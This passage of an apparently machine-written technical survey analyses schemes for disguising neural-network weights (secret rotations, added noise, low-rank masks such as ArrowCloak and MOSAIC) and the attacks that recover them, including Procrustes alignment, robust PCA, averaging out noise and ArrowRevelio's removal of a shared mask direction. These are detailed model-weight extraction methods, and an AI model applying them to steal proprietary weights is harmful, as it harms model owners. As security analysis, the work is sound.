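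The commenter may have had other transformations in mind, such as moving the weights in directions in which a particular trained network happens to be flat. The theorems above rule these out inside a single attention layer, at least for typical weights. The question is less settled for whole networks. Wang and Wang conclude that the full model has only the symmetries of its layers combined, but Tran and colleagues write that they know of no complete account across the layers of a deep model. They also point to a symmetry that a layer-by-layer list would miss. In networks that use RMSNorm normalisation, including Qwen2.5, the defender can apply the same rotation S to the vectors that pass between all the layers, provided every matrix that reads or writes those vectors changes to match.

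Rotating the entire network by S is a better defence than rotating each head separately, because the product W_QᵀW_K then changes between versions, becoming SW_QᵀW_KSᵀ. The formula W_Q′U, which failed to remove O, does remove S, which acts on the other side of the matrix. S also acts on the embedding matrix, the table that holds one vector for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. If that table is E = UΣVᵀ in one version, it is ESᵀ = UΣ(SV)ᵀ in another. The intruder can take the SVD of the table, read off SV, and use it to bring every layer of the network back to a common basis, up to the same ambiguities from signs and ties as before.

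All these attacks rely on the versions being equivalent apart from rounding. Brown and colleagues suggest breaking that equivalence by adding small structured noise to each version, which loses some accuracy.

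## Adding noise to the rotated weights

Brown and colleagues tried adding noise that was heavy-tailed, sparse or both. Heavy-tailed noise changes many entries of a matrix slightly and a few by a lot, while sparse noise changes only a few entries. The added noise raised the reconstruction error of the SVD and QR decompositions by nearly 50% each, but lowered the MMLU score by 6%. They concede that a sophisticated attacker could easily filter out the noise, but do not describe how.

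The experiment takes up a single sentence, which omits the model, the noise level and the error before the noise was added. If that error was tiny, a 50% increase leaves it tiny. A complete SVD or QR decomposition reproduces any matrix exactly, including one with added noise, so "reconstruction error" must refer to something else, perhaps the distance from the clean weights. Whatever it refers to, we cannot tell from it whether fragments of different versions still fit together, which the defence is supposed to prevent.

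Suppose version t of a weight matrix is W_t = R_tW + E_t, where R_t is the secret rotation and E_t is the noise. The server never removes E_t, so the noise has to be small enough for the noisy weights to give users good answers. An intruder who finds R_t and undoes it gets W + R_tᵀE_t. Undoing the rotation in both of the paired matrices leaves the function unchanged, so these weights work exactly as well as the server's. If the intruder combines fragments of several versions, each fragment has its own error, but none of the errors is larger than the noise already in the server's weights.

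A little training would probably repair much of the remaining damage. In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per weight, which distorts the weights badly, and then trained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its MMLU score recovered to 54.9, compared with 56.5 for the original. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same training, about the same as guessing.

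So the intruder does not have to filter out the noise. Noise can protect the weights only if it stops the intruder from finding the rotations.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

The defender can draw the noise E once or draw it again for every version. If the defender draws it once and serves R_t(W + E), all the versions are exactly equivalent, so the intruder can treat W + E as the original and use any method that works on rotations without noise.

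Fresh noise makes the versions differ, but it also gives the intruder many independent measurements of the same weights. If the errors are independent and have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of N aligned versions has an error of about σ/√N. For example, if a weight is 0.050 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.008, four aligned versions might have values of 0.058, 0.043, 0.055 and 0.046, which average 0.0505. This average is off by only 0.0005, while the typical error after four versions is 0.004. After 16 versions, the typical error is 0.002, a quarter of the noise in the weights the server runs, so the intruder could end up with a better model than the users have.

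Mixing fresh and fixed noise doesn't help much, because the fresh part averages out and the fixed part leaves the versions consistent with one another. Adding the same E after every rotation, so that W_t = R_tW + E, is worse. Uniformly random rotations average to zero, so the intruder can recover E by averaging the versions, without aligning them first.

Recovering a matrix from copies that have each been randomly rotated and given fresh noise is a standard problem in statistics, with applications in imaging molecules whose orientations are unknown. Pumir, Singer and Boumal (2019), in *The generalized orthogonal Procrustes problem in the high noise regime*, study N observations of the form Y_i = Q_iX + σE_i, where the Q_i are random rotations and the entries of E_i are independent Gaussian noise. They prove that above some noise level no method can reliably determine the rotations. They also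 show how to recover X, up to one overall rotation, without determining the Q_i, so a defender who hides the rotations has not necessarily hidden X.

The method uses the matrix Y_iᵀY_i, which contains the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. Without noise, this matrix would equal XᵀX in every version, whatever the rotation. With noise, its average over N versions approaches XᵀX + dσ²I as N grows, where d is the number of rows. Subtracting dσ²I and factoring the result gives X. The squared error falls as σ²/N when the noise is small and as σ⁴/N when it is large, and no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. A defender can therefore add more noise to make the intruder wait for more versions, but cannot prevent recovery. The noise also has to be small for the network to work, so the σ²/N rate applies in practice.

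This method requires the keys to be rotations. If the defender uses arbitrary invertible keys on an attention head, the intruder can average the query-key products W_Q′ᵀW_K′ instead. When the noise in the two matrices is independent and has mean zero, the error terms average to zero, so the average approaches the true product and the intruder doesn't need to subtract anything.

Heavy-tailed noise can distort an average. If a fifth version of the weight above is 0.950, the mean rises to 0.230, but the median is 0.055. For such noise, Pumir and colleagues suggest a median of means, which splits the observations into several groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages.

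The intruder can also remove large outliers before aligning anything, and a random rotation makes this easier. It spreads the length of each column about evenly over the column's entries. In a head of size 128, a column of length 1 has entries of typical size 0.09, and entries more than five times as large are so rare that one would expect fewer than one in a matrix of 128 × 4,096. Anything bigger is almost certainly noise. (The query and key matrices of a model with rotary position encoding are an exception. The permitted keys there mix entries only in pairs, so large entries may belong to the trained weights.)

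### Separating sparse noise from low-rank weights

An intruder can exploit the low rank of the weights to remove sparse noise of any size. For example, the rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 40, 6) and (3, 6, 9) would all be multiples of the first if the 40 were a 4, so the matrix they form looks like a rank-1 matrix with one bad entry. The ordinary SVD is poor at removing such noise, because a single badly corrupted entry can pull its best low-rank fit arbitrarily far from the original matrix.

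Robust principal component analysis does it reliably. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, start from a matrix M = L₀ + S₀, where L₀ has low rank and S₀ is sparse, with entries of any size in unknown places. They solve

minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M.

Here ‖L‖_* is the sum of the singular values of L, and penalising it favours low-rank matrices. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and penalising it favours matrices with few non-zero entries. For an n₁ × n₂ matrix, λ = 1/√max(n₁, n₂), so it needs no tuning. The problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

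Candès and colleagues prove that with high probability the solution is exactly L₀ and S₀, under three conditions. The first keeps L₀ from being sparse. If L₀ has rank r and singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then each row of U must have squared length at most μr/n₁, each row of V must have squared length at most μr/n₂, and each entry of UVᵀ must have absolute value at most √(μr/(n₁n₂)). The constant μ is at least 1, and a small μ means that the singular vectors are well spread out. Second, the corrupted entries must lie in uniformly random positions and make up at most some constant fraction of the matrix. Third, for an n × n matrix, the rank r must be at most a constant times n/(μ(log n)²).

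A single version of a single attention head does not meet these conditions. Its key matrix might be 128 × 4,096 with rank 128, the highest possible rank, so it has no low-rank structure that would distinguish the weights from noise.

Robust principal component analysis would find nothing to remove from the query-key product, although the product's low rank (128, for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix) makes it look more promising. The defender adds noise to the two factors, and one bad entry in the key matrix changes a whole column of the product, so the errors in the product are not sparse. They also don't raise its rank, because the product of two noisy factors still has rank at most 128.

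The method becomes useful when the intruder stacks several versions of one matrix. The key matrices OW_K from all the versions have the same row space, because O only recombines the rows. With 32 versions, the stack is 4,096 × 4,096 and, apart from the noise, still has rank 128. The noise stays sparse because the intruder has not multiplied it by anything. The intruder doesn't need to align the versions first, and each O can be any invertible matrix. If every O is a rotation, all rows of U have the same length, which is the most even spread possible. How well V is spread depends on the trained weights, and no choice of O can change it.

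The theorem doesn't guarantee success at this size, because it leaves its constants unspecified and n/(log n)² is only about 59 for n = 4,096. In experiments, the method worked at ranks well above what such a calculation suggests. Candès and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the entries of a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix of rank 100, then recovered the matrix in about a minute on a desktop computer, with a relative error of roughly one in a million. That rank is 5% of the dimension, compared with 3% for the stack of 32 versions.

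A careful defender could violate the second condition by corrupting the same few columns in every version. The errors would then also have low rank, so the method could not separate them from the weights. But the intruder could align the versions using the other columns and then take medians in the corrupted ones.

### When noise turns the SVD basis

Noise does real damage to the recipe that uses the SVD as a canonical form, since near-ties between singular values already make it sensitive to rounding. The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this sensitivity precise for symmetric matrices. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove, a symmetric matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and one adds a symmetric error E. The angle θ between the old and new jth eigenvectors then satisfies

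sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λ_{j−1} − λ_j, λ_j − λ_{j+1}),

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. Yu and colleagues also prove a bound for the singular vectors of any matrix, a variant of a 1972 theorem by Wedin, in which the gaps are between squared singular values.

The matrix [[2, 0], [0, 1]] has an eigenvalue gap of 1, and adding the error [[0, 0.01], [0.01, 0]] turns its eigenvectors by 0.6°. The matrix [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] has a gap of 0.01, and the same error turns its eigenvectors by 32°. In the second case, the bound on the sine of the angle is 2, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1.

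Real heads could easily be in the second situation. If the 128 singular values of a head were spread evenly between 0 and 10, neighbours would be about 0.08 apart, and an error of size 0.1, 1% of the largest singular value, would exceed every gap. The intruder would compute noticeably different bases from different versions, and a query matrix in one basis would not fit a key matrix in another. Near-ties don't cause problems for elimination, but it multiplies the noise by the inverse of the square block K₁. A large square block often has at least one very small singular value, which makes the inverse large, so noise can defeat this simple recipe too.

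Instead of using the canonical form, the intruder can align one version, Y₁, directly with another, Y₂, using the same Procrustes formula R̂ = UVᵀ that aligns a model with its public base model. When two singular values are nearly equal, noise can still rotate U and V by large angles, but it rotates them together, so the rotations cancel in UVᵀ.

In the example, let Y₁ be [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] and let Y₂ be the same matrix with the error added, so the correct rotation is the identity. The SVD bases differ by 32°, but the Procrustes rotation is off by only 0.003°. Other errors of the same size could turn the solution further, but not by more than about 0.6°. Pumir and colleagues prove a related bound for recovering X from XᵀX. The bound depends on the smallest singular value of X, not on the gaps between singular values.

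People who merge neural networks already align attention heads this way. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) bring one model's weights as close as possible to another's before averaging them. Since the same rotation acts on a head's query and key matrices, they add the two matrix products and take the SVD of the sum. The computation time for each head grows as the cube of the model's width, and matching a whole pair of models took between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds. Their models differed by much more than noise, for example because they were fine-tuned on different datasets, so versions of one model should be easier to align.

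*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) notes that this matching finds only rotations, optionally with a single scale factor. For an arbitrary invertible key, the intruder can instead use ordinary least squares, which doesn't require R̂ to be a rotation.

Generalised Procrustes analysis can align more than two versions at once, and *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) recommends it for matching more than two attention heads. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Generalized Orthogonal Procrustes Problem via Generalized Power Method* (Ling, 2021) analyses an efficient algorithm for it under Gaussian noise. The algorithm's error is within a factor of the dimension and a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any method could achieve.

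The alignment can be very accurate because so many numbers constrain it. Suppose the noise is 10% as large as a typical weight and the singular values are roughly equal. With 4,096 columns, the error in R̂ adds about 2% of a typical weight to each entry, much less than the noise already there. With 512 columns, it adds about 5%.

Noise does add one requirement for the intruder. A canonical form lets the intruder process each version separately, but Procrustes alignment needs a reference, which is a set of columns the intruder has seen in both an earlier version and the current one. Without noise, 128 such columns are enough for a head of size 128. With noise, the intruder wants several times as many. If the intruder could see only a few columns of each version, noise might prevent a match. It makes little difference against the intruder in the original paper, who reads the whole layer every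 time.

### Noisy equations without a modulus

Finding a rotation from noisy weights amounts to solving noisy linear equations, as does attacking LWE. In Y₂ ≈ RY₁, each row of R is a secret vector of 128 numbers, and each of the 4,096 pairs of matching columns in Y₁ and Y₂ gives one noisy equation about it. The main difference is that these equations lack LWE's modulus q.

Take the secret s = (3, 5) from the earlier LWE example, this time with four equations, errors of +1 or −1 and no modulus:

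4s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 48
10s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 39
s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 49
8s₁ + 8s₂ ≈ 63

Least squares gives s ≈ (2.84, 5.13), which rounds to the correct answer. Reducing the right-hand sides modulo 17 changes them to 14, 5, 15 and 12, and the same formula then gives (0.09, 1.66), which rounds to (0, 2). The errors are no larger than before, but each right-hand side has lost an unknown multiple of 17 (34 in the first three equations and 51 in the last). Least squares treats 14 and 48 as far apart, although they are equal modulo 17. A solver can try all 289 possible secrets when there are two unknowns, but with 500 unknowns there are 17⁵⁰⁰, which is too many to try.

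*LWE Without Modular Reduction and Improved Side-Channel Attacks Against BLISS* (Bootle, Delaplace and colleagues, 2018) analyses the version without the modulus, called integer LWE. It proves that the problem can be solved efficiently under mild conditions on the distributions of the coefficients and errors, as long as the variance of the errors does not exceed that of the exact results by a superpolynomial factor (one that eventually outgrows every fixed power of n). The algorithm is least squares followed by rounding. The number of equations must be at least a constant multiple of the number of unknowns, and at least a constant multiple of (σ_e/σ_a)² log n, where σ_e and σ_a are the standard deviations of the errors and the coefficients. When the errors are uniform or Gaussian, any method needs at least about (σ_e/σ_a)² equations, so this algorithm is nearly optimal.

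Cryptographers have mistaken one problem for the other. BLISS is a digital signature scheme based on lattices. As *Security Analysis of Integer Learning with Errors with Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes, an attacker who measures a device while it signs can obtain noisy linear equations in the secret key. In 2017, researchers attacking BLISS dismissed these equations as too similar to LWE to be useful. They used a more complicated leak instead, and their attack took over a month of processor time and worked for only about 7% of keys. Bootle and colleagues noticed that the equations had no modulus. Their least-squares attack needs more measurements, around 20,000 instead of 512, but it is much faster and works for every key. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues cite the same result in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), where they examine the claim that LWE protects ArrowCloak, a scheme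 for masking weights.

LWE can use small errors because the modulus hides the size of each exact result. Ordinary weights have no modulus, so only the size of the noise could hide them. By the bound for integer LWE, the errors would have to be superpolynomially larger than the quantities they hide, and a network with that much noise in its weights would compute nothing useful.

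## ArrowCloak and its claimed proof of hardness

ArrowCloak masks the weights of a model on a customer's device, where a secure processor corrects the results that an untrusted graphics chip computes. Wang, Dong and colleagues designed it after breaking five earlier schemes for this setting, and argued in *Game of Arrows* (2025) that recovering the weights would amount to solving the learning with errors (LWE) problem. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke the scheme and showed that this argument fails.

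The secure processor has to correct the result with little computation. Multiplying one input by a 768 × 768 weight matrix, a common size in the models that both groups tested, takes 589,824 multiplications on the graphics chip, and the correction can use perhaps a few thousand.

### Directions that permutation and scaling preserve

In these schemes, the inputs are the rows of a matrix X and a layer computes XW, so each column of W produces one entry of each output. Most earlier schemes shuffle the columns of W, multiply them by secret scale factors, or both. The secure processor can easily undo these changes by reordering and rescaling the outputs. One scheme, GroupCover, mixes the columns by matrix multiplication, but correcting its outputs takes too much computation.

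Shuffling and scaling by a positive factor do not change a column's direction, and fine-tuning hardly changes it. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, from each fine-tuned column to the columns of the public base model. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from the column it came from, 0.80 from the next closest and 0.995 from a random one.

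Their attack, ArrowMatch, pairs each masked column with the public column closest to it in direction. Suppose the public model has columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning turns the first into (3.1, 3.9). If the defender halves this column and moves it to another position, the attacker sees (1.55, 1.95). Its cosine is 0.9996 with (3, 4) and 0.03 with (4, −3), so it clearly came from (3, 4).

The attacker then rescales each masked column to the length of its public partner. Fine-tuning may have changed the column's length, so this is only roughly right, and the attacker briefly trains the resulting model on labelled examples obtained by querying the device. This requires fewer than 1% as many examples as the original training set contains. Across the five schemes, the stolen models scored on average 1.67 times as high as models trained on the queries without access to the masked weights,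 compared with 1.70 times when the weights had no protection at all.

### One mask direction for every column

ArrowCloak adds a mask that changes the directions. If the fine-tuned matrix W has columns w₁, …, w_n, the defender draws secret coefficients k₁, …, k_n and computes

v = k₁w₁ + … + k_nw_n.

The defender then replaces each column w_i with p_iw_i + q_iv, where p_i and q_i are also secret, and shuffles the results. If D is the diagonal matrix of the p_i, q is the column vector of the q_i and P is a permutation matrix, the graphics chip receives

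W_obf = (WD + vqᵀ)P.

For example, let the fine-tuned columns be (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). With k = (1, 1, 3), the mask direction is v = (0, 0, 5). With p = (1, 3, 2) and q = (4, 1, 3), the masked columns are (2, 1, 21), (3, 6, 8) and (−2, −2, 17). If the first public column is (2, 1, 0.8), its cosine is 0.43 with the correct masked column but 0.74 with the second, so ArrowMatch pairs it with the wrong column.

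The graphics chip returns Y_obf = XW_obf, and the secure processor recovers the true output as

XW = (Y_obfP⁻¹ − (Xv)qᵀ)D⁻¹.

This is cheap because Xv is a single number for each input. With 768 columns, the secure processor needs 768 multiplications to compute Xv, another 768 to scale it for each column and 768 to rescale the outputs, or 2,304 in total. (It also hides X from the graphics chip with a one-time pad and checks the returned results, using methods from earlier work.)

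In tests by Wang and colleagues, ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch's success to within about 10% of what an attacker could achieve if the whole model ran inside the secure processor. It changed the directions of the columns over 900 times as much as earlier schemes did. On a machine with Intel SGX, a widely used secure processor, inference with ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model inside the processor. Wang and colleagues put the masking overhead at 0.46 times that of splitting the model without masks.

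These tests measured protection against ArrowMatch, which compares columns two at a time. For protection against other attacks, Wang and colleagues relied on LWE.

### The argument from LWE

Since v = Wk, the masked matrix is also W_obf = WHP, where H = D + kqᵀ. Undoing the mask therefore means multiplying by S = (HP)⁻¹. If W_pre is the matrix of the public base model, then

W_pre = W_obfS + (W_pre − W).

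This resembles the LWE equation b = As + e, with several secret vectors side by side. W_pre corresponds to b and W_obf to A, and the attacker knows both. S is the secret, and the change made by fine-tuning, E = W_pre − W, corresponds to the errors. Wang and colleagues multiply each of the four matrices by 2ᵐ, round the entries to integers and treat the equation as holding modulo a large prime. They conclude that ArrowCloak reduces to LWE.

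LWE requires errors from a suitable distribution, so the paper also examined the distribution of E. Its histogram looked like a bell curve, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant departure from a normal distribution. E's standard deviation exceeded 2√n, about 55 for n = 768.

The threshold of 55 is a weak test because it applies after the multiplication by 2ᵐ. If fine-tuning changed the weights by 0.001 on average, m = 15 would give a standard deviation of about 33 and m = 16 would give about 66, so the designer can meet the threshold by choosing a larger m. Liu and colleagues repeated both checks on 473 layers of six fine-tuned models. All 473 layers exceeded the threshold, but only 118 had normally distributed errors after rounding. These 118 included all 73 layers of a BERT model and none of the 256 layers of two image generators.

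### Why the argument fails

The reduction runs in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues start from masked weights and rewrite them in the form of an LWE problem. At best, this would show that solving LWE is one way to remove the mask, not that removing the mask is as hard as solving LWE.

The rounding also breaks the equation. Suppose that an entry of W_obf is 0.5 and an entry of S is 0.25, so their product is 0.125. Multiplying all three numbers by 16 gives 8, 4 and 2, but 8 × 4 is 32, not 2. The product contains the factor of 16 twice, and reducing modulo a prime doesn't remove the extra one. Dividing by 16 in modular arithmetic would remove it but would also amplify rounding errors. Modulo 101, dividing by 16 means multiplying by 19, which correctly turns 32 into 2 but turns 33 into 21, so a rounding error of 1 becomes an error of 19. Liu and colleagues point out that a valid encoding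 would need both a rescaling step and an account of the rounding errors, and that ArrowCloak has neither.

ArrowCloak's matrices do not have the distributions that LWE requires. In LWE, A is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. ArrowCloak computes both W_obf and E from W, and testing the distribution of E alone cannot detect this dependence. The secret S is also far from random. A general 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 free entries, but S depends only on the 2,304 numbers in p, q and k and on the order of the columns.

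Chiang, Zingg, Kostiainen and Capkun had found a flaw in the same argument a few weeks earlier, in an appendix to their paper on a masking system called MOSAIC. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, an observer can distinguish the original outputs from those produced when E is replaced with fresh, independent Gaussian noise. This is possible because W + E is exactly the public base model, which anyone can download, and W plus fresh noise is not. Wang and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly to either critique.

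### Disguising an LWE problem as masked weights

A reduction in the right direction would start with an LWE problem and disguise it as an ArrowCloak model. In the earlier example modulo 17, the secret is (3, 5) and the equations are 4s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 14 and 10s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 5. The reduction is given the equations but not the secret. It could give the attacker [[4, 7], [10, 2]] as the masked weights and (14, 5) as a column of the public base model. The hidden fine-tuned column is then (13, 6), the exact right-hand sides. It differs from the public column by 1 in each entry, as it might after fine-tuning.

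If the attacker recovers (13, 6), the reduction can easily turn that answer into the secret. It has two equations without errors, 4s₁ + 7s₂ = 13 and 10s₁ + 2s₂ = 6, and elimination gives the secret (3, 5).

The disguise is harder, because the attack only has to work on weights that look like ArrowCloak's. There, S is the inverse of a diagonal matrix plus a rank-1 matrix, up to the order of the rows, and such an inverse is again a diagonal matrix plus a rank-1 matrix. With two columns, this is hardly a restriction. With three columns, the entries off the diagonal must satisfy

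s₁₂s₂₃s₃₁ = s₁₃s₂₁s₃₂

once the rows are in the right order. Random non-zero numbers modulo 17 satisfy this equation only one time in 16. With 768 columns there are a great many such equations, and random LWE secrets would practically never satisfy them all.

The disguised masked weights would also be uniformly random, whereas every column of a real ArrowCloak matrix contains a multiple of the same vector v. An attack that starts by looking for v could therefore break ArrowCloak every time but be useless against LWE.

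The lack of a proof does not by itself provide an attack. When W_obf is square and invertible, solving W_obfS = W_pre by least squares does not recover the fine-tuned weights, even though the equation holds over the real numbers, without a modulus. The solution is a matrix that turns the masked weights back into the public base model, which the attacker already has. To get the fine-tuned weights, the attacker has to use the special properties of S.

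### Finding and removing the shared direction

The attack by Liu and colleagues, ArrowRevelio, uses the fact that all the masks point along v. It needs only the masked weights and the public base model, with no queries to the device.

The attacker first subtracts the average column from every column of W_obf and computes the SVD of the result. The leading left singular vector, û, estimates the direction of v because v, a sum of hundreds of columns, is much longer than any one of them. The released ArrowCloak code draws each k_i from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so for 768 perpendicular columns of equal length, v would typically be about 68 times as long as a single column.

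Liu and colleagues also bound the error. Let λ be ‖v‖² times the sum of the squared differences between the q_i and their mean, which measures the strength of the mask. Let δ measure the strength of everything else in the centred matrix multiplied by its own transpose, including the cross terms between weights and mask. The angle θ between û and the true direction then satisfies

sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ.

The ratio δ/λ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n under mild conditions, mainly that the columns do not largely cancel in the sum v, so wider matrices are easier to attack. The largest ratio in any layer of three models was 0.00059, for which the error bound is about 2°. The actual error never exceeded 0.032°.

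Next, the attacker removes the component along û from every masked column and every public column. In the three-column example, this removes the third coordinate. An SVD of only three columns would give a rough estimate of û, so the example assumes that the attacker already knows it. The masked columns become (2, 1), (3, 6) and (−2, −2). The first public column becomes (2, 1), which has a cosine of 1 with the correct masked column and 0.8 with the second, so the attacker now matches it correctly.

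With hundreds of columns, two public columns might still best match the same masked column. The attacker computes the cosine for every pair and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Liu and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole permutation if the cosine of each correct pair exceeds those of all competing pairs by a sufficient margin. When the columns keep nearly all their length after the projection, the worst measured ratio requires a margin of about 0.27. The distances that Wang and colleagues measured suggest a typical margin of about 0.8.

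The last step is to estimate the scale factor and the amount of mask in each column. For a masked column w_obf paired with a public column w_pre, the attacker chooses p and b to minimise

‖w_obf − p·w_pre − b·û‖²

and computes (w_obf − b·û)/p as the recovered column. In the example, the best fit of (2, 1, 21) to (2, 1, 0.8) has p = 1 and b = 20.2, which gives (2, 1, 0.8). The true fine-tuned column was (2, 1, 1).

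The error in the third coordinate arises because the attacker cannot tell how much of the masked column along û is mask and how much is a change from fine-tuning. The fit always sets the recovered column's component along û to its public value. In every other direction, the recovered column keeps the fine-tuned weights, up to any error in p. With one mask direction out of 768, losing the fine-tuning in that direction does little harm.

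### How well the attack works

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, using the coefficient distributions in ArrowCloak's released code. The attack correctly paired between 99.92% and 100% of the columns, and took 11.5 seconds on BERT.

For the three classifiers, the recovered copies gave the same answers as the fine-tuned originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The copy of the image classifier was the least accurate, at 90.78% compared with 92.37% for the original. The BERT and GPT-2 copies scored slightly higher than their originals, presumably by chance. The copy of a model that outlines polyps in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output.

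The evidence is weaker for the two image generators. The attack paired all their columns correctly to within rounding, but given the same prompts and random seeds, the copies' images differed visibly from the originals' in accessories, backgrounds and outlines. Image generation takes many steps, so small errors in the weights may accumulate. The main subjects of the images stayed the same, which might be enough for an attacker, but no task score measures how good the copies were.

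Normally distributed errors did not help the defence. BERT passed both checks that Wang and colleagues used, and the attack still paired all its columns correctly. Liu and colleagues also built an image classifier whose differences from the public base model were Gaussian by design, and the attack paired 99.91% of its columns.

The attack depends most on having the exact public base model. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-2's true base model with a separately trained GPT-2, only 0.09% of the columns matched. The recovered model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 91.06% to 51.83%, which is barely better than guessing.

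An attacker with several candidate base models can find out which is right. For each masked column, Liu and colleagues measure how much more closely it matches its best partner in the candidate than its second best, then average the result over the model. The true base model scored 0.80 and the other candidate scored 0.009. A developer who trains a model from scratch and never publishes an earlier version would avoid this attack, although the SVD would still reveal the mask direction. But Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak for models fine-tuned from public ones, and their LWE equation contains the public weights.

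The attack could also fail if the mask were too weak to stand out in the SVD. That would not necessarily help the defender, because a weak mask changes the directions of the columns less, and ArrowMatch uses those directions. Changing the secret coefficients regularly, as Wang and colleagues suggest, would not help much either, because the attack needs only one masked copy of the weights.

### Masks with more directions

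One repair is to use r mask directions instead of one, which makes the mask a matrix of rank r. The attacker then removes the r leading singular vectors. If r is secret, the attacker can estimate it by finding the largest ratio between successive singular values, which is where the strong mask directions end. On BERT, this gave the correct r in every layer at all nine ranks that Liu and colleagues tried, from 2 to 512.

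The results for BERT on film reviews show what the extra directions achieve and how much computation they require. The last column compares the arithmetic in the secure processor's correction with the arithmetic the processor would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Columns paired correctly | Same answer as the original | Cost of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
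| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The columns can still be paired because even 512 mask directions leave 256 of the 768 dimensions unmasked, which is enough to recognise a column. The copies get worse because the fit returns the public base model's values in every mask direction. At rank 512, two thirds of each recovered column comes from the base model and one third from the fine-tuned model, and this mixture agrees with the original no more often than a coin toss would.

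At that rank the defence is pointless, because the correction takes as much arithmetic as the work it was supposed to avoid. Lower ranks save some work but let the attacker copy more of the model. The agreement figures may also make the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker in these tests made no queries. ArrowMatch includes a short round of training on labelled examples, and the same training might improve a partly recovered model. Liu and colleagues did not test this combination.

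### MOSAIC and masks that include noise

Chiang and colleagues criticised ArrowCloak in their paper on MOSAIC, a system that also uses low-rank masks. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC as a data-centre system in which a trusted graphics chip passes most of its work to untrusted ones. MOSAIC hides both the model and the user's input from the untrusted chips, and bases its security on LWE and LPN. According to *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026), it combines low-rank factors with additional noise, so the key holder recovers the results only approximately.

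Cohen and colleagues study how well low-rank masks hide matrices without the noise. They work over a finite field with q elements and mask both matrices that the server multiplies. If these matrices are uniformly random, masks of rank r hide them well even from a server with unlimited computing power. For q = 2 and r = 10, the server has less than a 50.05% chance of guessing any given entry correctly. If q is large, even masks of rank 1 hide such matrices well.

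The guarantee can fail for trained weights because they are not uniformly random. Cohen and colleagues extend their bound to other distributions, but it is useful only if the server's prior knowledge amounts to less than about 2r entries. For two 768 × 768 matrices and r = 10, that is 20 entries out of more than a million. A public base model provides far more information than that. If the server has a list of candidate matrices, it can subtract each from what it receives and check whether the remainder has rank at most r. If only one candidate passes, the server has identified the matrix.

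Adding noise can defeat this test and allow a real proof of hardness based on LWE. In a simple version, the defender publishes W + UV + E modulo q, where U is a uniformly random thin matrix with r columns, V is a uniformly random wide matrix with r rows, and E contains small random errors. Each column of UV + E is a set of LWE equations, with the coefficients in U and the secret in the corresponding column of V. If the decision version of LWE is hard, the mask UV + E is pseudorandom, so it hides W whatever the attacker already knows. This proof shows that an attacker who could break the mask could also solve LWE, which ArrowCloak's argument did not show.

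This mask has the same low-rank structure that made ArrowCloak breakable, but the attacker cannot recover it. Reducing the numbers modulo q prevents an SVD from revealing the structure, and the errors prevent elimination modulo q from revealing it, even if the attacker knows W exactly. The key holder, who knows U and V, can still subtract UVx with little computation by computing Vx first. The mask then contributes only the error Ex, which is small if the entries of x are small.

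The rank r is now the number of unknowns in the LWE problem, so it has to be in the hundreds. For r = 512 and an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, computing U(Vx) takes an eighth as many multiplications as the full product. With the same r and a 768 × 768 matrix, it would take more, so this kind of mask saves computation only in wide models.

MOSAIC has to do more than this simple version because it also hides x, and a masked input is no longer small. Its guarantees come with some loss of accuracy and speed. Noise in the calculation can occasionally cause errors, and the trusted chip does not verify the results it gets back. Merbaum and colleagues compared MOSAIC with their own system on a 72-billion-parameter model. MOSAIC used three untrusted chips, and its trusted side took 43 milliseconds per generated token (a word or part of a word). Their system used one untrusted chip, and its trusted side took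 19 to 27 milliseconds, but it prepared its masks in advance and does not hide the model.

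## Stacked masks and reused noise on user devices

ArrowCloak's mask has low rank because the secure processor must be able to remove it with little computation, and Liu and colleagues used that low rank to break it. Other schemes that put disguised weights on a customer's graphics chip must also keep the computation needed to undo the disguise small. Most of them rely on one of four simple operations, and a single attack defeats all four, even in combination. Reusing random numbers also saves computation, but it can let the device's owner recover the exact weights.

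### Four building blocks

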